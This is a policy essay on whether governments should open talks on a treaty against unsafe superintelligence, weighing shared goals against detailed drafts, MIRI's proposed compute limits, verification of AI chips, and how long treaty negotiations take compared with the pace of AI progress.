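Some campaigners want governments to begin talks now on a treaty against unsafe superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Sceptics object that nobody knows what such a treaty would contain. The campaigners reply that treaties begin with a shared goal, and negotiators work out the rules later. They argue that this treaty already has a clear goal, to stop anyone building superintelligence until it is safe, and that experts believe governments could verify and enforce a ban.

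The campaigners admit that much is still undecided, such as which chips to track, who may use them and which countries have to join first. They expect negotiators to settle some of this and leave the rest to later updates. They think the Pandemic Agreement is weak because governments never agreed on its purpose, and that an AI treaty could avoid this mistake.

Others who hold this view compare an AI treaty with free trade talks. Two governments agree that they want more trade, but each has industries to protect, and they find out over several rounds whether their red lines are compatible. It is therefore premature to claim that China or the United States "will never agree", because nobody knows their red lines yet. Either might accept a rule it dislikes in return for concessions elsewhere.

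Much of this fits the record. The leaders at Vladivostok left most of SALT II to their negotiators, and Australia accepted a beef quota that its farmers had ruled out. But some talks on deep arms cuts have opened with a detailed proposal. In 1921, for example, the United States began by listing the warships it wanted to scrap. Trade negotiators also start with more than a shared aim, because they can copy whole chapters from earlier agreements. No earlier treaty limits the training of AI models, so someone has to invent the definitions and counting rules before or during the talks. The red lines are already partly known, since American officials have signalled that they will not give up their country's lead, and Chinese officials that they will not accept being held back.

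### Whose goal it is

The claim that the goal is shared is weaker. Governments have so far agreed on much less than a ban on superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want such a ban, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they judged that neither the United States nor China was then worried enough to halt AI development. A sceptical article in Lawfare attributes the belief that AI threatens humanity's existence to "an increasingly influential group", which falls short of a consensus among states.

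Many campaigners know this and are trying to create the consensus. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, on the order he has in mind. Company leaders would first agree to pause if the others do, then the United States and China would make the same conditional promise, and other countries would follow. Under this plan, the parties would agree on their shared aim before the treaty talks or in their first stage.

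Even if governments adopted the aim, the word "unsafe" would leave the hardest part of the bargain for later. Two groups that both want to prevent unsafe superintelligence already disagree about what that requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, proposes a halt that could last for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes this as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries keep building more powerful systems, but slowly. Both groups could sign a declaration against unsafe superintelligence and still disagree about whether a company may train a larger model next year.

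Governments could do the same. An American president might sign because he is confident that American companies will build advanced AI safely, while a Chinese president might sign because he is confident that they won't. The real dispute would then be over who decides that a system is safe, and what everyone has to stop doing until that decision.

Campaigners mainly cite nuclear history, arguing that the goal of avoiding nuclear war guided governments through decades of separate treaties. Some add that nuclear powers have generally promised not to use the weapons first, but most have not. China has promised this without conditions since its first test in 1964, and India has promised it with exceptions. The Soviet Union made the pledge in 1982, but Russia dropped it in 1993, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have never made one. All these governments wanted to avoid nuclear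 war, but they could not agree on even this simple rule that might help prevent it, because several believed that the option of striking first helped to deter war.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began with a formally agreed aim. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the UN General Assembly unanimously passed its first resolution, which created a commission to propose how to eliminate them from national arsenals.

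Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the commission, presented the American plan on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

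Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would work out the controls separately, and the veto would stay.

The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and governments did not finish a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968.

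Campaigners who want to start without a draft cite the Baruch Plan as a warning against writing the whole solution before the talks. They are partly right, because Baruch's insistence on removing the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. But the dispute about who would disarm first would have come up in any serious talks, with or without a draft, and the American and Soviet proposals exposed it within a week. Both sides kept their shared aim throughout the argument, but this did not help them settle it. A deal may have been impossible, since Stalin had made the bomb a priority in 1945 and may have been unwilling to give it up on any terms.

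A treaty on AI would face a similar problem over which step comes first. The country in the lead would want inspectors in place before its companies stopped, while a country behind would want to wait until the leader had stopped before letting inspectors in.

### A treaty with the numbers filled in

MIRI took the opposite approach and drafted a treaty. Its staff believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, has fifteen articles, most with notes on historical precedents. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and the amount of computing power in one place, measured in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

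| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists | More than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| AI chips in one place or linked together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

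Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week at full speed to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so their owner could break the ban only very slowly. The ban is strict by the standards of existing AI. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

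Governments would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides by consensus, supported by a technical body that could pause a training run if it found worrying behaviour. The agreement would also ban some research. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^24 operations to reach today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the limits would stop working.

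Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary*, members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on facilities that were developing superintelligence. Members would try to deny AI chips to countries that did not join. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence afterwards.

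MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they negotiate verifiable limits and test the inspections together. This is close to what the campaigners against drafting want, but MIRI has also described where the process should end. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second step.

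### What a draft is good for

A draft treaty can be useful even if no government adopts it. Writing one requires making choices that a shared aim can hide, and others can then object to those choices.

MIRI's proposed treaty changed between versions. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave a new agency a 15-member council, with the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. The council took most decisions by majority. If the agency did not answer a request to train a model within 30 days, the developer could normally go ahead. In the later version, the council begins with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. Inspectors from both countries must approve every monitored training run in writing.

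The change would stop other states from outvoting either power. But it would also require an American company to get a Chinese official's signature before training a model smaller than many already on the market, and vice versa. The rule might cross a red line in Washington or Beijing with or without the change. Officials can ask their own ministries and companies about a specific rule like this, but they could hardly do the same with a promise to prevent unsafe superintelligence.

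Some critics also doubt that any superpower would hand authority to a body it could not easily leave. One of the drafters replied that they had little expertise on withdrawal and expected hard bargaining over it. The drafter added that the draft assumes leaders already fear superintelligence, and that a country outside the agreement would risk losing its supply of AI chips. Another critic pointed out that the research ban in effect lets a committee decide which research is dangerous. The drafters conceded that they did not yet have a good way to draw that boundary.

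A broader objection is that a flawed treaty could be worse than none, because the most cautious companies would stop while secret programmes continued. The Soviet Union ran a huge germ-weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Defenders reply that even a failed treaty can buy time. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and did not test a bomb until 2006.

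Plan A has had similar scrutiny. Governments would hold back improvements in AI software from about 2030 but let computing power keep growing, to roughly 100 times as much by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that if the deal then collapsed, AI systems could use all that hardware to improve themselves. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes this self-improvement about five times as fast. By that estimate, self-improvement would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as without the plan, and about 600 times as fast in 2040.

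To deter cheating, Plan A would put nearly all American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, where the United States could. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out such an attack, because the other would retaliate and both countries would lose most of their advanced industry. Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly.

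The plan also shows what each side would give up. The United States' share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. An American government determined to keep its lead could reject the plan on those figures alone. The same government might have signed a declaration in favour of a "verified slowdown" without noticing the threat to its lead.

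A third proposal, A Narrow Path, would impose a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared it with seven others. Four of the eight would make training illegal above a set amount of computing. MIRI's limit is the lowest, at 10^24 operations, another is 10^25, and A Narrow Path and a fourth proposal set theirs at 10^27. Even supporters of a ban therefore differ by a factor of a thousand on where to set the limit. About 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, so the lower limits would outlaw training models that already exist, while the highest would have allowed larger ones.

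The campaigners are right that governments can meet before settling this number. But they would need several detailed options soon afterwards, because the number affects which chips inspectors have to find and how much they have to see. A single draft could be a poor starting point if one side came to see it as the other's demand, as Moscow did with the Baruch Plan. Presenting several drafts as options would reduce that risk.

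### What inspectors could check

The campaigners' case depends most on whether compliance can be verified, since governments have little reason to bargain hard over terms they cannot enforce. Experts think a ban on large training runs could be verified, but not yet with much confidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Governments could start using these fairly soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. A determined government could probably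 get around these until researchers make substantial progress.

Later work has made some of the gaps clearer. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone are a weak check on hidden computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that rival governments could both trust to record a cluster's traffic, but the design is still only schematic. Checking the location of chips looks easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

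All the equipment has to be attached to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. In satellite images, inspectors can usually recognise a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s or more by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the owners of up to a few million others are harder to identify.

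The table combines their findings on detection with the time a hidden site would need to break the lowest and highest of the proposed bans. The times are for chips running at full speed, so real training would take perhaps at least twice as long.

| Size of site, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container, with ordinary air conditioning |
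| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually visible from space, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Difficult to hide, but possible |

A cheat could break MIRI's limit within weeks at a site that satellites would probably miss. Breaking a limit of 10^27 in a reasonable time would require a site large enough that others would probably notice it. The higher limit is therefore easier to verify, but it would permit much more powerful models. Governments that agree on the aim would still have to decide how much safety to give up for a rule they can check.

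A ban on research would be harder still to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including automated review of companies' code, monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors. Verification is difficult partly because much useful research needs little equipment. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and no known technique could find every cluster of that size. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to work best against secret projects, but is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

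### Intrusive checks as a red line

A government may accept a limit on AI and still refuse the inspections that would enforce it. The test-ban talks stalled over inspections even though both superpowers wanted to end testing. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical limits do.

Military sites are the most obvious difficulty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that states might have large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centres and might refuse to include them in an agreement. Even if those chips were doing nothing forbidden, other countries could not confirm it. Exempting military sites would make a treaty easier to sign, but a government could then train a banned model on an army base.

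Inspectors at a civilian site could also learn too much. MIRI's draft would give them supervised access to the code and data for each monitored run. An inspector could carry out a model, unlike a missile, because the files that make up a leading open model come to about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices or data and would log their access to the data, but they acknowledge that verification could still leak sensitive information. Companies and intelligence agencies would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

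Better technology could reduce the intrusion. Baker and colleagues favour equipment that both sides have examined and that can analyse a facility's activity without revealing the models or code. But most of this equipment does not exist yet. If negotiators had to choose today, they would depend heavily on inspectors at the facility, interviews and spying. Whistleblower programmes would be less intrusive, though a government that punishes leaks harshly might object to those too.

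The demands could also grow. If rivals do not trust the monitoring devices, Barnett writes, they may insist on seeing everything that runs on the chips, or on having the chips switched off while foreign inspectors watch. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, a limit on training is no longer enough. Training may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few can run the finished model, so inspectors would have to monitor far smaller sites. Scher adds that governments could misuse some of the methods for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research, which gives civil-liberties groups a reason to oppose them as well.

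How much inspection a government will accept depends partly on what it has to hide. In December 1959, while their test-ban negotiators were arguing about inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets each party's observers visit any station on the continent at any time. Neither had military secrets there. Governments could start similarly with AI by trying out inspections at civilian data centres that use older chips and hold no valuable models. They would not need a draft treaty to do this, and the objections from each side's companies and security services would show which checks a later draft could include.

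## How long negotiations take, compared with the pace of AI

The best data on how long talks last come from trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced talks and when they announced a deal. The gap averaged 28 months, though it varied widely.

Trade talks took longer when more countries took part and when those countries came from different regions. In Moser and Rose's model, doubling the number of countries cuts the chance of finishing in any given month by about 36%, and drawing them from more than one region halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. How much the partners already exported to each other made no measurable difference. Worldwide trade rounds have also become longer. In 1947, 23 participants finished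 a round in six months, while the Uruguay Round of 1986–94 had 123 participants and took 91 months. But later rounds also covered more subjects, so the number of countries may not be the only reason.

American trade agreements have gone faster. Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, examined 20 bilateral deals. On average, the United States signed them 18 months after talks began and put them into effect after 45 months, according to the investment firm Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025). The deal with Jordan took four months to sign. The one with Panama took more than three years to sign and eight and a half to take effect, according to Hutt's *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take* (2016). Deals signed in a presidential election year took about 40% less time than others, and deals with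 monarchies took about half as long, though 20 deals is a small sample for such comparisons. Freund told the shipping news site gCaptain that about a fifth of an agreement probably takes four fifths of the time.

These averages leave out talks that failed. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken, 2021) traced 68 attempts by the United States and Canada to negotiate trade agreements between 1980 and 2020, and found that 46% failed. The failed talks lasted about 37 months on average, compared with 22 for the rest. Canada negotiated with four Central American countries for 113 months, then gave up and concentrated on a deal with Honduras alone.

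### Arms-control treaties, fast and slow

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | Entered into force | Start to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | July 1963 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 3 weeks |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | January 1967 | October 1967 | 7 months |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 11 months |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 years |
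| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 9 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Late 1960s | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 25 years |

The durations depend heavily on when one starts counting. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took three weeks from the opening of the Moscow talks, but nearly five years from the first Geneva session in 1958. The six years for the INF Treaty include more than a year without talks after the Soviet Union walked out. After it was signed, START took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up, and the United States and Russia had to bring in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

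In all three fast treaties, two or three powers settled the main terms among themselves, and they had earlier texts to work from: an Anglo-American draft for the test ban, a 1963 UN declaration for outer space and START for New START. None of the three required a party to accept a new kind of inspection on its territory. The slow treaties all required governments to destroy weapons and admit foreign inspectors to places they had never opened. Six hand-picked treaties can't prove much, but a treaty limiting the training of AI models would resemble the slow group in needing new inspections and having no earlier text to copy, though it could still begin with only two governments.

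### What deadlines do

Negotiators often settle at the last moment. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Ankara, 159 pairs of students bargained by chat over how to divide a sum of money, and both got nothing if they ran out of time. Pairs with ten minutes reached 41% of their agreements in the final minute, and only 4.5% of the pairs failed. Pairs with 90 seconds reached 73% of their agreements in the last nine seconds, and 31% failed. Their opening demands were no further apart than those of the ten-minute pairs, but they had less time to close the gap. Lawsuits often settle late too. In one sample, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day itself.

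Each side waits because the other may give in first, as in Fearon's theory of delay. A deadline removes that reason to wait if both sides believe the deadline will hold.

The effect may be weaker in treaty talks. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier studies and found that time pressure changed negotiators' strategies less in complex negotiations than in simple ones, and less when the opponent was inflexible. Diplomats also bargain on behalf of others, and *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law* (Galbraith, 2015) cites an experiment in which people under time pressure conceded more when bargaining for themselves but less when representing someone else. In another experiment it cites, two groups had equal time, but the group that believed its time was short found fewer deals that benefited both sides. A tight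 deadline may therefore discourage the trades across issues that treaties often need.

Progress in treaty talks does bunch up near deadlines to some extent, as it did in the Kennedy Round, and the United States signed more than half of the 20 deals Freund and McDaniel studied in presidential election years. Talks on chemical weapons had gone on for over twenty years, mostly without deadlines, when President George H. W. Bush called in May 1991 for a target date. The negotiators gave themselves one more year and sent a text to the UN General Assembly in September 1992. The target date was probably only part of the reason they finished, because the Cold War was ending and Bush had also dropped American demands to keep a small stockpile and the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

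Deadlines work better when countries lose something by missing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, and countries that had not ratified by around that date risked missing the first election to its executive council. According to Galbraith, fourteen countries ratified in the final week, including the United States, whose Senate had been hostile to major treaties.

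Governments faced few immediate consequences when they missed their target dates for the Pandemic Agreement and the plastics treaty. Even when missing a deadline would have serious consequences, the parties may not reach agreement if they are far apart or expect an extension. In April 2025 President Trump paused new tariffs for 90 days so that other countries could negotiate, but the pause produced only two deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days*. Trump then extended the pause.

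Haste can also make an agreement less durable. *Time to Agree* (Pinfari, 2011) compared 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts, and case studies from the same research found that low time pressure sometimes helped agreements last because rebel groups could settle their own differences before the official talks. Governments with divided ministries may also need time to settle their differences first.

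### How far AI could move during the talks

METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems to measure their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows what would happen if that pace continued, and at the slower pace of 2019 to early 2025, when a doubling took about seven months.

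| Length of talks | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in time horizon | Growth if a doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 3 times |
| 28 months, the average for regional trade deals | 7.8 | 220 times | 16 times |
| 60 months | 16.7 | About 100,000 times | 380 times |

The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026. Multiplying that by 220 gives about 5,900 hours, or three years of full-time work, and multiplying it by 100,000 gives about 1,400 years, which no test could measure.

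The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how long the trend will hold. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. Growth could also speed up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a METR review which found that by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

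The measurements are also imprecise for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports an estimate for one model that ranged from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most real work depends more on context than its tests do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show slower growth on real tasks than the extrapolations predict. Even at the slower pace in the table, the length of tasks that AI systems can handle would grow 16-fold during a 28-month negotiation.

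### Limits that go out of date and leads that change

A fixed technical limit may be out of date by the time governments sign it. Suppose they open talks with a proposed cap of 10^24 training operations, as in MIRI's draft, and better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds a year. After 28 months, a developer could do with 10^24 operations what took 1.3 × 10^25 at the start. After 45 months, the average time the United States takes to put a trade deal into effect, 10^24 operations would achieve what originally took 6 × 10^25. The treaty would then permit models that its negotiators had meant to ban. A rule that people must control nuclear weapons does not go out of date in this way, because it contains no number.

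A government's red lines may also change during the talks. Konken found that a change of leader often altered what Canada or the United States wanted from a trade negotiation. A change in which country leads in a technology can also alter what governments want, as happened with multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs).

By 1970 the United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. The United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with inspections, which would have stopped the Soviet Union from developing its own. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them but not on testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither accepted the other's proposal. By the middle of the decade the Soviet Union was fitting MIRVs to missiles larger than the American ones, and in 1974 Henry Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the implications earlier. The United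 States and Russia signed a ban on land-based MIRVs in 1993, but it never took effect.

With AI, the lead could change within a single negotiation. If one country is six months ahead when talks open, 28 months is more than four times as long as its lead. If that country starts to expect a rival to overtake it, it might accept a cap it had refused, while the rival might lose interest in a cap it had asked for. But this uncertainty could also help, because a government that cannot predict who will be ahead when the treaty takes effect has some reason to prefer a rule that treats both sides alike.

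### Freezes, annexes and an early start

Governments can freeze part of a competition while they negotiate the rest. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that for five years they would build no new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and would cap the number of missile launchers on submarines. Both continued to observe the agreement after it expired in 1977, while they worked on SALT II. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both kept fitting missiles with multiple, independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). It also left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, and Congress asked that the next treaty set equal limits.

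An interim freeze on AI computing power could have two weaknesses, because AI methods would keep improving and the leading country would stay ahead. A short freeze with a fixed end date would be easier to accept than a permanent cap, but it would have to start soon after talks began to be of much use.

Another option is to put the numbers in a technical annex that governments can change without ratifying the treaty again. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such an annex, which lists the chemicals under the strictest controls. A change recommended by the executive council passes if no member objects within 90 days. If any member objects, all the members decide. Members first added chemicals to the list after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition that October, the members agreed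 on it in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020.

That was about 20 months from proposal to effect, or more than five doublings at METR's latest rate. An annex on AI would need a quicker procedure. The ozone treaty lets a majority speed up cuts for everyone, but the United States and China seem unlikely to let others outvote them on AI. They could instead let a technical body lower a limit at once, and either government could veto the change later. But a company might then have to stop a training run before its government had decided whether to object, which could itself cross a red line.

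Governments can also start negotiating before a technology is in use. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put them there, and no country appears to have done so since, although the United States accused Russia in 2024 of developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit. The ban was easy to accept partly because neither superpower had much use for such weapons. AI companies and their governments, by contrast, have already invested heavily in the systems that a treaty would limit. Talks that start early can also take a long time. Those on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not yet produced a treaty.

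An early start would still give governments time for slow work that does not depend on who is ahead, such as agreeing on definitions and testing inspection equipment. It could also leave them with a text to use if their interests changed suddenly, as the Anglo-American draft of 1962 did for the test-ban negotiators in Moscow.
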